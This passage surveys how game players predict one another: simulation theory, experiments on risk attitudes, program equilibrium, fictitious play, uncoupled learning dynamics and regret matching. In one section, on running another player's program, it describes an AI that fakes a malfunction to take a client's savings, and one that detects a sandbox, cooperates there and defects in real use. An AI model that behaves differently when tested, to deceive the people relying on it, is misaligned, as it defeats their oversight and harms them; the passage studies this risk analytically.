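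An engineer faces a similar choice when she wants to know how a wing will behave. She can solve the equations for airflow or test a scale model in a wind tunnel. With the wind tunnel she doesn't need to know the equations, but the model has to resemble the wing.

### Goldman's three steps

Larrouy and Lecouteux use the Stag Hunt to illustrate Goldman's version. Suppose Ann wants to predict Bob's choice, and the payoffs are in dollars (3 each for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 2 or 1 for a hare).

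1. Ann creates pretend beliefs and desires that are supposed to match Bob's. She might pretend to want as many dollars as possible for Bob, and to believe that Ann is 70% likely to hunt stag.
2. She feeds these into her own decision process, which runs "off-line", meaning that it reaches a decision without making her act on it. Hunting stag is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and hunting hare is worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so the process arrives at stag.
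3. She attributes this decision to Bob. Since she now expects him to hunt stag, she does best to hunt stag too.

Ann need not do the arithmetic consciously. She may just find that, in Bob's position, stag seems the better idea.

Ann's prediction is reliable if her pretend beliefs and desires resemble Bob's real ones and her decision process resembles his. It can go wrong if either condition fails. If Bob actually thinks Ann is only 30% likely to hunt stag, she can correct the number and try again. If Bob makes decisions in a quite different way, better inputs may not help.

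### Gordon's shared world and Heal's co-cognition

On Goldman's account, Ann must also look inward and recognise the output of her off-line process as a decision to hunt stag before she can attribute that decision to Bob. Gordon thinks this is far more work than a brain needs to do. On his account, a predictor starts by assuming that the other person is acting in the world as she herself takes it to be. He calls this *agent-neutral coding*, because the same information guides her own plans and her predictions of other people, without being labelled as anyone's.

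Suppose Ann sees Bob walking towards a puddle. Her own planning system already treats a puddle as something to step around, so she expects him to step around it. She doesn't first work out that Bob believes there is a puddle. She has to remove the puddle from her model of his planning only if he walks straight into it while absorbed in his phone. Gordon compares this to video compression, which saves space by assuming that each frame is the same as the last and storing only the differences.

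Simulating someone with a false belief takes more work than simulating someone who is ignorant. If someone has moved Bob's treasure while he was away, Ann must leave out the fact that it has moved and also add a pretend fact, that it is still in the old place. To attribute knowledge, an agent that starts from a shared world only has to leave the inputs as they are. Gordon thinks this explains why some young children and non-human primates can attribute knowledge to others but not belief, while researchers have found nobody with the opposite pattern.

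Heal's version, which she calls *co-cognition*, covers less of the mind, and she defends it on different grounds. If Ann wants to know what Bob will conclude about a chess position, she has to think about the position herself, and no list of psychological laws could replace that thinking. Heal regards this as a point about what it takes to understand another thinker, whereas Goldman and Gordon are proposing hypotheses about how the brain works. Co-cognition applies only where one thought gives a reason for another. Ann can find the move Bob has most reason to make by studying the position, but she can't learn how alcohol would affect his play that way.

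### Does simulation avoid modelling desires?

Gordon's version makes the best case that it does. In an earlier chapter, *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, he concludes that when a person's planning system turns to someone else's behaviour, it keeps her own beliefs and desires by default and changes them as needed. Setting them all aside would throw away a lot of good information, since most people share her dislike of wet feet, for example. But if the system kept them all, she could never understand anyone who differed from her.

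Gordon's example is predicting whether a sprinter will run round a puddle in her lane or through it. Few people have seen this happen often enough to have learned a rule. Gordon says he projects his own competing desires onto the runner and uses details, such as whether it is a practice run, to settle which prevails. The desires affect the prediction, but he never has to work out what the runner wants. Rebecca Saxe, a neuroscientist on the theory-theory side, told him that she agrees about most everyday cases. She wrote that we usually explain actions by what is valuable or good, and mention what somebody wanted only as a correction.

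The objection is that the default works only when the target wants much the same things as the predictor. A matcher predicting a mismatcher with the same beliefs will get it wrong, because her own decision process produces the opposite choice. To predict correctly, she must replace her desire for the faces to match with a desire for them to differ, and then she is modelling the target's desires. In Goldman's version, the predictor models those desires from the start, because Ann's pretend inputs include what Bob wants.

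Desires also matter when the default happens to work. If a matcher correctly predicts another matcher, she succeeds because they share a desire, and a mismatcher who used her own desires to predict the same player would get the wrong answer. Simulation therefore gives no reason to think that the target's beliefs are enough to determine its choice, since the prediction also relies on the predictor's own desires. It does show that a predictor can sometimes do well without attributing any desires to the target.

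How often she can do so depends on whom she meets. Gordon suggests that the default served people well for most of human history, when they lived in small groups with similar habits and tastes, and that strangers from distant cultures require many more corrections. Some corrections are easy because they concern a person's position more than her personality. A diner can predict a waiter fairly well by imagining the job. Similarly, a player in matching pennies shouldn't assume that her opponent wants the faces to match just because she does, but she can assume that her opponent also wants to win.

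### Errors that follow the predictor's own tastes

If people predict others by using themselves as models, their mistakes should lean towards their own preferences. Such mistakes are common. *Deciding to simulate* (Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth, 2026) cites studies in which people learning someone else's preferences started from their own. Their predictions often remained biased towards their own preferences even after they had learned what the other person liked.

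Theory-theorists can explain this too. Someone who applies a theory of choice has to assume some level of risk tolerance for the target, and her own is a natural guess. Saxe has also argued that other errors count against simulation. A predictor who uses her own mind to simulate her target should reproduce any irrational quirks they share, yet people often fail to foresee such quirks in others.

Stuchlý and colleagues tried to separate the theories by shifting people's attitude to risk. They assumed that people would not notice the shift and so could not allow for it. In three online experiments, participants chose repeatedly between a safe option, worth 15 or 25 points, and a gamble that paid either more than that or nothing. They made the first 104 choices for themselves. Half the participants saw mostly attractive gambles and half saw mostly poor ones, then everyone saw the same balanced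 set. Earlier research suggested that a middling gamble would look better after a run of poor ones, so participants who had seen mostly poor gambles should then accept more gambles than the others.

In the control experiment, 266 people kept choosing for themselves in the second stage. In another, 266 people predicted what an "average, typical person" would choose. In the last, 199 people predicted the choices of two invented characters. One would bet a day's income on a sporting event, often breaks the speed limit and puts 5% of their income into volatile stocks. The other avoids such bets, drives within the speed limit and puts 5% of their income into a savings account.

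| Whose choices? | Did people who had seen poor gambles accept more? | Correlation with participants' own earlier choices (after good gambles, after poor gambles) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | Slightly more (*p* = 0.076) | 0.78, 0.70 |
| Average person | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | 0.24, 0.29 |
| Cautious character | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | 0.42, 0.29 |
| Risk-seeking character | No clear difference (*p* = 0.50) | 0.09, 0.01 |

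(The *p* values give the chance of a difference at least this large if the earlier gambles had no effect.)

To find out what had changed, Stuchlý and colleagues fitted a model in which a prize of *x* points has a value of *x* to the power α. With α = 1, 40 points are worth 40/15, or about 2.7, times as much as 15 points. With α = 0.5, the value is the square root of the points, as it was for the risk-averse hunter in the previous section, and 40 points are worth only about 1.6 times as much as 15. If we ignore the model's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, someone offered 15 points for certain or a 50% chance of 40 should gamble if α is above about 0.71. People who had seen poor gambles had a higher α than the others when they chose for themselves and when they predicted the choices of the average person and the cautious one. When they predicted the risk-seeking character's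 choices, α did not differ between the groups.

α describes how much a person values prizes, so it represents a desire rather than a belief. The experiment therefore seems to have slightly changed participants' own desires, which then affected their predictions for two of the three targets. For the risk-seeking character, they may have replaced their own attitude to risk with the one in the description. They were not just accepting a fixed share of gambles on the character's behalf, because a model in which they weighed each gamble fitted their choices better.

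One weakness in the evidence is that the manipulation affected people's own choices less than their predictions, which is odd if the predictions inherited the bias from the choices. Stuchlý and colleagues found a partial explanation in people's tendency, when choosing for themselves, to stick with whichever option they had chosen more often before. This habit worked against the contrast effect and was weaker in predictions. The researchers had not expected the result for the risk-seeking character, and similarity to the participants does not fully account for it. The characters were also invented, so the experiments could detect a bias but could not measure the accuracy of predictions.

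A theory-theorist might also object that the earlier gambles changed how the numbers looked, so that a person applying a theory would have used the same distorted numbers. But then the predictions for the risk-seeking character should have shifted too. The most natural reading, which Stuchlý and colleagues also favour, is a mixed one in which people use their own valuations for some targets and rely on them much less for others.

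### Where a player's beliefs come from

Ann's simulation of Bob started from a pretend belief that she was 70% likely to hunt stag. She had to get that number from somewhere, but it concerns her own choice, which she had not made yet. Larrouy and Lecouteux think epistemic game theory avoids this problem by working backwards. Theorists find an equilibrium and then give the players whatever prior beliefs would lead them to it. Those beliefs cannot help a player decide, because nobody can construct them without already knowing what she will do.

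Larrouy and Lecouteux instead make two assumptions about a player who simulates another. When she believes something and has no idea whether the other player believes it, she assumes that he does. She also expects him to choose by the rule she would use in his place, given his aims. So the model still requires desires. In their examples, she infers his aims from the payoff matrix by assuming that he wants the largest payoff he can get.

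A player who assumes that others share her beliefs ends up treating the payoffs as *common belief*, which means that both players believe them, both believe that both believe them, and so on without end. Suppose Ann has seen the payoffs and knows nothing about what Bob has seen. She assumes that he has seen them too, so she now believes that both of them know the payoffs. She has no idea whether Bob believes *that*, so she assumes he does, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. Game theorists usually just assume common belief, and critics complain that no real person could hold infinitely many beliefs. A simulating player doesn't have to hold them all, as long as she could produce any of them when she needed it.

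#### Massaging

Ann's beliefs about what Bob will do must also be compatible with his being rational. Larrouy and Lecouteux adapt a procedure for this from the economist Ken Binmore, who calls it *massaging*. A player imagines what her gut feelings would be in each situation that might arise. The resulting probabilities will probably be inconsistent, so she revises them until they are consistent.

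In the Stag Hunt, Ann is drawn to stag by the chance of 3 dollars and to hare by the certainty of at least 1, and she doesn't know what will decide her choice. If she imagines having chosen stag, she concludes she must be in an optimistic mood, and because she is using her own mind as a model of Bob's, she expects him to be optimistic too. If she imagines having chosen hare, she expects him to be pessimistic. Say she would give Bob a 0.8 chance of hunting stag in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Stag is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 dollars to her, and hare is worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Larrouy and Lecouteux call beliefs like these *action-dependent*. Ann knows she cannot influence Bob, but she treats her choice as evidence about his.

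Massaging rules out some beliefs. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might pay each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Ann cannot consistently believe that both players will cooperate whatever the other does, because if Bob expected this from her, he would earn more by defecting. She can consistently believe that both will always defect, or that each will cooperate if and only if the other does, provided in the second case that she is sure they will both end up cooperating. If she thought they might both end up defecting, her beliefs would imply that Bob could do better by cooperating unconditionally, since a partner who always matches him would then cooperate too and he would get 2.

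A *subjective belief equilibrium* occurs when every player does what is best according to her massaged beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the others' acts. Every Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes is a subjective belief equilibrium. So is any combination of acts that *Pareto-dominates* a Nash equilibrium, meaning it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has two subjective belief equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but only one Nash equilibrium.

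The theory now allows more outcomes than before, which makes it less useful for prediction. It also doesn't guarantee that the players will reach any of them. If Ann's massaging leads her to expect mutual cooperation and Bob's leads him to expect mutual defection, she cooperates, he defects, and both have predicted wrongly. Larrouy and Lecouteux accept that reasoning alone doesn't determine which beliefs people form. They think these beliefs depend on social norms, shared experience and which options stand out, and that game theorists should study these things.

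Binmore rejects action-dependent beliefs. He argues that if two rational players reason alike, they do so because the same conclusion is right for both, and that neither can make the other cooperate by cooperating. Larrouy and Lecouteux answer that they are describing how people form beliefs, and that people do seem to reason this way. They cite a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which players cooperated more often when they did not know the other's choice than when they knew that the other had cooperated. This is some evidence that people hold action-dependent beliefs, but a predictor also needs those beliefs to be accurate, which depends on how similar the two players really are.

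#### A target who decides differently

Suppose Bob is a *maximin* player, who always picks the act with the best worst case. He hunts hare, because hunting hare always earns him at least 1 and hunting stag could earn him 0. Ann plays best responses. Even if she knows exactly what Bob believes and how much he wants each outcome, she will wrongly predict that he hunts stag if she applies her own decision process to his beliefs and desires. If she acts on that prediction, she hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

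Larrouy and Lecouteux say that a simulator who has made a wrong prediction revises her beliefs about the target's mental states and tries again. Ann could conclude that Bob expected her to hunt hare, which would make hare his best response. This revision works until Bob gets good evidence that she will hunt stag. Her simulation then predicts that he will hunt stag, but if he is a maximin player, he will still hunt hare. Ann was wrong about how Bob decides, so changing the beliefs she attributes to him can't permanently correct her predictions.

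### Running the target's own program

Ann could avoid this problem if Bob were a computer program that she could run. This would work whether the program maximised expected utility, played maximin or looked up its moves in a table, and she would need no opinion about what it believed or wanted.

The difficulty comes when both players are programs and each can run the other. Theorists study this in *program games*, in which people submit programs to play for them and each program can read the other's code. The usual test is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Caspar Oesterheld, who researches such games, explained in a podcast interview with Filan (*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Suppose each player can either add 1 to its own payoff (defect) or add 3 to the other's (cooperate). Each gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4.

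An early solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both people submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither person can gain by switching to something else. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. A more robust approach is to respond to what the other program does, most obviously by running it and making the same choice. This works if only one player does it, but if both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither reaches a decision.

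*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain eventually ends. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players, who both cooperate.

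Nobody can profit by submitting something else. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *q* when it faces Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so the opponent's expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

As long as ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with *q*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 3. With ε = 0.01, an opponent that always defected would earn only 1.03.

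One drawback is the computing time. On average the chain has (1 − ε)/ε further levels, or 99 when ε is 0.01, and nearly all of them only call the next one. Another drawback, which Filan raised in the interview, is that the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although it could safely defect and get 4. Oesterheld was not sure that this is a mistake, because someone may have submitted the unconditional cooperator as part of a larger scheme to check how other programs treat it.

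Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can *prove* that the opponent will cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that proofs may be impossible to find when the opponent is something like a large neural network, whereas one can still run it. They built programs that support a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's original. They also proved that, unless the programs have access to a shared source of random numbers, running one another cannot produce every equilibrium that comparing code can. (A further way round the regress, the reflective oracle, belongs with the theorems on learning.)

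In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two AI agents that together watch a simulation of their own interaction before they choose. After watching a single simulation, they know that they are the real players and that nothing they do now can change what the other has seen, so both defect. But if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on down, with perhaps a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation starts, no agent can tell whether it is real or in a simulation that others are watching. An agent gains by defecting only if it is real, and any given agent probably isn't. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this situation is strategically equivalent to repeating the game with no fixed end, where the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation.

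### When a player will pay to run the program

In practice it may cost something to run another player's program. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble make $25,000 each. Bobble could also instruct it to fake a malfunction and take everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

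| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Run the AI, then decide** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, in which Alice runs the AI, Bobble would defect if she trusted it, so she walks away. Walking away is still an equilibrium when she can run the AI, but there is now a better one. Alice cannot always run the AI in that equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would be wasting $7,000. Both she and Bobble have to randomize their choices.

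Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its options. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she checks, so it is indifferent if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6. She therefore checks, by running the AI, with probability 5/6. Checking costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 when Bobble would have defected, so she is indifferent if Bobble defects with probability 7/100. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

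If the price of a run fell to $1,000, Alice would still check five times in six in this equilibrium, because that figure depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble, however, would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%. If the price rose above $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues proved that much of this holds generally. Whenever a player runs the other's program only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. Between certain threshold prices, a change in the price alters how the other player behaves but not how often the first player checks.

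They also proved that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that running the other player's program lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Simulation does not benefit both players in every game. In matching pennies, a player who knows her opponent's beliefs and desires can only break even in equilibrium. If she can run the opponent and see which face it will show, she wins every round, so she should be willing to run it even if doing so lowers her payoff by up to 1. This assumes, as Kovařík and colleagues do, that the run reproduces the result of any random choice. If the program tosses a fresh coin each time, she learns nothing from a run about the toss in the actual game.

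Sometimes both players would prefer that neither could simulate the other. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of two people who could start a profitable business together, with one of them protecting the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the first one's choice of password, he would use it to steal the money. The first person would expect this and refuse to start the business.

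All these results assume that the program Alice runs is the one she will deal with, but Bobble might show her false code or change the code afterwards. They also assume that the AI can't tell the sandbox from the real account. If it can, it may cooperate in the sandbox and then take her savings. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

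## Forecasting a player from past behaviour, without its goals

Even if Ann can't run Bob's program and has no reason to think that he decides as she does, she may know what he has done before. If he has hunted stag on 18 of the last 20 mornings, she can give him a 0.9 chance of hunting stag today and choose her own best response without any opinion about what he wants.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

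*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) is the best-known defence of playing this way. The reprint in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) opens with a quotation from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who insisted on treating probability as a long-run frequency. On that reading, a stranger's choice in a game played once has no probability. Kadane and Larkey treated probabilities as degrees of belief, so a player can always have one for each act open to her opponent. To choose her own act, she needs only these probabilities and her own payoffs.

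Some of game theory's classic distinctions then matter less. A player does the same calculation whether she faces one opponent or ten, and whether or not her gain is somebody else's loss. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly became more important. In a repeated game, what Ann does today may change what Bob does tomorrow, so she needs to forecast how he would respond to each of her possible actions.

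In *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), the philosopher Isaac Levi explains where they thought the probabilities should come from. No principle of Bayesian rationality determines what a player should expect of other people. Whether those people maximise expected utility, what they want and what they think of her are empirical questions, and she should use whatever evidence she has, including their past behaviour. Players can meet all these demands without ever reaching a Nash equilibrium.

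Harsanyi replied in a comment on the paper (1982) that this approach ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that equilibrium theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even when she doubts that her opponents are fully rational.

Knowing that an opponent is rational helps a player predict his choice only if she also knows something about what he wants, but then it can be enough to settle the prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma played for dollars, she can be sure that a rational stranger who wants as many dollars as possible will defect, even if she has no record of his play. Harsanyi is clearly right about cases like this. In the Stag Hunt, however, either act could be rational for the same stranger, so she has to get her probabilities from somewhere else.

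Kadane and Larkey could accept all of this, since they wanted players to use every kind of evidence, including evidence about goals. The remaining dispute is whether rationality also settles what to expect when the payoffs leave several acts open. The argument continued in a one-page reply and a rejoinder, and others joined the following year. James Kahan, in *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983), described the two approaches as closely related but with real differences. Michael Rothkopf, in *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), proposed models in which rational analysis only partly influences competitors. Kadane and Larkey complained, in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), that researchers often confuse advice about how to play with claims about how people do play.

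#### An experiment on expectations

Roth and Schoumaker (1983) also contributed a note on some empirical results. They had recently tested the disputed point in an experiment, described in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982). Thirty students bargained in pairs over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Both players demanded a share. If the demands were incompatible, each player could repeat the demand or accept what the other had offered, and if both repeated, neither got anything. Because a player could only win the prize or get nothing, the chance of winning served as a measure of utility, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

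Two groups of ten spent the first 15 games playing a computer, which they believed was other students. In one group, the computer pushed for 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, worth an average of $8 to each. In the other, it pushed for an equal split of the tickets. Members of a third group played each other throughout. In the last ten games, everyone played members of their own group and could see how each opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

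When they reached agreement in those last games, the $40 players averaged 27 tickets in the first group, 50 in the second and 43 in the third. The differences did not fade over the ten games. All three groups had the same utilities and the same options, so a theory that predicts from these alone cannot explain the differences.

Harsanyi had proposed such a theory in 1977. Suppose a player demands a share *p* and her opponent demands *p*′. If she thinks he will repeat his demand with probability *q*, repeating hers is worth (1 − *q*)*p* and giving way is worth 1 − *p*′. She should repeat her demand only if *q* is below (*p* + *p*′ − 1)/*p*, which Harsanyi called her *risk limit*. He assumed that both players would expect the one with the lower limit to give way. If the $10 player demands 80 tickets and the $40 player demands 50, their limits are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the $10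 player should give way. But the $40 players in the first group had learned to settle for much less than half, and mostly kept doing so.

The groups were small, but the result supports Kadane and Larkey on the disputed point. Experience gave the players expectations that the payoffs did not determine, and the players then made those expectations come true by acting on them. The experiment does not show that goals are irrelevant, because anyone predicting these players would also have assumed that they wanted more tickets.

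### Fictitious play

The simplest way to turn a record of past play into a forecast is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950. A player counts how often her opponent has chosen each act, treats the frequencies as probabilities for his next act, and plays a best response. She needs her own payoffs to work out that response, but not his.

Suppose Ann and Bob both do this in matching pennies, where Ann wants the faces to match and Bob wants them to differ. Each shows heads when indifferent, as in the first round. The counts below list heads first, then tails.

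| Round | Bob's past acts | Ann shows | Ann's past acts | Bob shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | Heads | 0–0 | Heads | Ann |
| 2 | 1–0 | Heads | 1–0 | Tails | Bob |
| 3 | 1–1 | Heads | 2–0 | Tails | Bob |
| 4 | 1–2 | Tails | 3–0 | Tails | Ann |
| 5 | 1–3 | Tails | 3–1 | Tails | Ann |
| 6 | 1–4 | Tails | 3–2 | Tails | Ann |

After six rounds Ann has shown heads three times and Bob once. After 20 rounds the counts are 13 and 10, and in the long run both frequencies approach one half, as in the Nash equilibrium. But Bob plays in streaks. He shows heads once, then tails five times, heads nine times and tails 13 times. Someone who noticed this could beat him in nearly every round by assuming he would repeat his last move. A 50% forecast matches his long-run average but predicts his next move very poorly. Fictitious play misses the streaks because it assumes that the opponent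 shows heads with a fixed probability, when in fact Bob is also choosing his moves by counting Ann's.

The frequencies of players' choices can even approach an equilibrium while the players predict each other wrongly in every round. Suppose two people keep meeting in a corridor and pass safely only if both choose "left" or both choose "right". Ann starts with a count of 1 for Bob choosing left and 0.5 for right, and Bob starts with the opposite counts for her. She goes left, he goes right, and they collide. Her count is now 1 for left and 1.5 for right, so she switches to right, while the same reasoning takes him to left. They collide again and keep switching and colliding forever, so each chooses left half the time, which is an equilibrium frequency.

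Convergence results for fictitious play and similar rules mostly cover games with a special structure. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, give three examples: two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss; two-player games in which one player has only two acts; and *potential games*, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by switching acts. Outside such classes, the frequencies may never settle, as Lloyd Shapley first showed in 1964 with a two-player game in which each player has three acts.

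### Adjusting without knowing what the others want

A cleverer rule might do better with the same information. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule for adjusting a player's strategy *uncoupled* if it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. It may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing. They consider this restriction natural because what other players do is "much easier to observe than why they do it".

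"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies rules for changing strategy that can depend on a player's own payoffs but not on the other players' payoffs. The rules are deterministic, change strategies smoothly in continuous time, and respond to current strategies but not to earlier play. The paper proves that no such rule leads players to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. The proof does not assume that the players are rational or even try to raise their payoffs.

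One version of the proof uses a game by James Jordan. Ann, Bob and Carol each show a coin. Ann gets 1 if her coin differs from Bob's, Bob gets 1 if his differs from Carol's, and Carol gets 1 if hers differs from Ann's. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads with probability 0.5. If Carol's payoff for showing heads against Ann's tails rises from 1 to about 1.08, Carol is indifferent only if Ann shows heads with probability 0.52. In the new equilibrium, Ann therefore shows heads with probability 0.52, while Bob and Carol still do so with probability 0.5.

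1. If the rule leads to equilibrium in the new game, Ann must stay where she is when she is at 0.52 and the others are at 0.5.
2. Ann's own payoffs are the same in both games, and her rule cannot depend on Carol's. She must therefore also stay at 0.52 in the original game, where she should move back to 0.5.
3. The same argument applies to every probability near 0.5, and to Bob and Carol. No player corrects her own small error while the other two are at 0.5.
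4. It follows mathematically that the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink add up to zero. They cannot all be shrinking, so the equilibrium is not stable in the way that Hart and Mas-Colell require.

Ann could correct her error only if she knew that 0.52 was too high, and whether it is too high depends on what Carol wants.

Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family can reveal the other player's payoffs. In matching pennies, for example, a player who knows that the game is zero-sum and knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. Fictitious play doesn't use Bob's goals, but it is guaranteed to converge in this game only because the type of game already restricts what his goals can be.

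The theorem is about whether players reach equilibrium, and Ann might still forecast Bob and Carol well while all three keep moving. If everyone did have correct probabilities for the others' acts, they would need only their own payoffs to choose best responses, and they would then be in equilibrium. The difficulty lies in getting there when everybody's behaviour keeps changing in response to everybody else's. (Foster and Young's theorem on rational players who try to predict each other belongs with the results on learning.)

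#### Searching at random

Players can get round the 2003 result if they may randomise and remember a little. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied repeated games in which each player sees everyone's acts but knows only her own payoffs. If players react only to the last round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time can guarantee reaching an equilibrium without mixed strategies in every game that has one. If they remember two rounds, this rule is enough:

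- If everybody has just done the same thing twice running, and your act is a best response to the others' acts, do it again.
- Otherwise, choose an act at random.

Once the players play an equilibrium twice in a row, they all stay there. If they repeat any other combination, at least one player is not playing a best response and chooses at random, so the search eventually resumes. The players reach equilibrium without forecasting anything, but this can take a long time. With ten players, two acts each and a single equilibrium, random choices hit the equilibrium twice in a row about once in 1024² rounds, or roughly a million. For mixed equilibria, players need longer memories, and rules of this kind reach only approximate equilibria.

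Deterministic rules can also do more if they keep extra information, such as a running estimate of where the payoffs are heading. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that, under a mild technical condition, for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all of her acts, some such rule leads to it from nearby. They also constructed pairs of games in which any rule that works for one game's equilibrium fails for the other's. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, observe that throughout this research players have difficulty because they do not know what their opponents want, and that memory and randomness help by letting them search.

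Players who knew everyone's payoffs could agree on an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but they would still face a hard computation. Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step of this is as hard as finding the equilibrium, for which no efficient method exists unless two classes of computational problem, P and PPAD, are the same.

### Regret matching

Players who ignore each other's goals can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium much more naturally. Suppose two hunters both hunt stag on sunny mornings and hare on cloudy ones. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern alone, so it is a *correlated equilibrium*. In general, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of acts such that, if a mediator drew a combination and privately told each player her part, nobody would gain by disobeying.

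In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell proposed *regret matching*, a simple rule for reaching such equilibria. After each round, a player works out how much more she would have earned, averaged over all rounds so far, if she had used some other act every time she used the one she has just played. This average is her regret. If it is positive, she switches to the other act with a probability proportional to the regret, and otherwise she repeats the same act.

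Bob could apply this rule after the six rounds of matching pennies above. He has just shown tails. He has shown it five times in all, winning twice and losing three times, for a total of −1. If he had shown heads in those five rounds, his total would have been +1. The difference of 2, divided by the six rounds, gives a regret of 1/3. If the rule divides regrets by 4 to turn them into probabilities, he switches to heads with probability 1/12.

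If all players do this, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in any game. *Adaptive Heuristics* (Hart, 2005) describes a large class of regret-based rules that produce rational behaviour in the long run. The players do not model each other's goals or forecast each other's actions.

The result is less useful to an outsider trying to predict the players. In the Stag Hunt, the set of correlated equilibria includes always hunting stag, always hunting hare, and using the weather to choose between them, and play need not settle at any single point in the set. The outsider would also need to know every player's payoffs to work out which patterns belong to the set.

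### When the game changes

So far the payoffs have stayed the same from round to round, which suits a predictor who relies on records. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran simulated tournaments in which the payoffs changed every round. They entered three kinds of player:

- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round.
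- A *goal-only* player tries to maximise its own payoff plus λ times its opponent's, and always assumes that the opponent is equally likely to choose either act.
- A *modelling* player has the same sort of goal, but it treats its opponent as a goal-only player and estimates the opponent's λ from its choices.

A player with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares equally about both payoffs, and one with λ = −1 wants its opponent to do badly. Qi and Vul used all three values for both kinds of goal-based player, making six types, and added tit-for-tat as a seventh. Every pair of types played 100 rounds, and the tournament was repeated to give 20 runs for each set of games. They compared tit-for-tat with the two selfish types, then simulated a population in which successful types multiplied.

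| Games | Average payoffs | Which types took over |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemmas with varying payoffs | About equal | Tit-for-tat |
| Symmetric games with two acts | Both goal-based types beat tit-for-tat | About 70% selfish goal-only, 30% selfish modelling |
| All two-player games with two acts | Modelling best, tit-for-tat no better than random | Selfish modelling |

Copying the opponent's last act makes sense when that act still counts as cooperating. If the payoffs can change completely between rounds, "top row" may be generous in one round and hostile in the next. A player that models its opponent's goals can still use what it has learned, because a selfish opponent remains selfish when the payoffs change.

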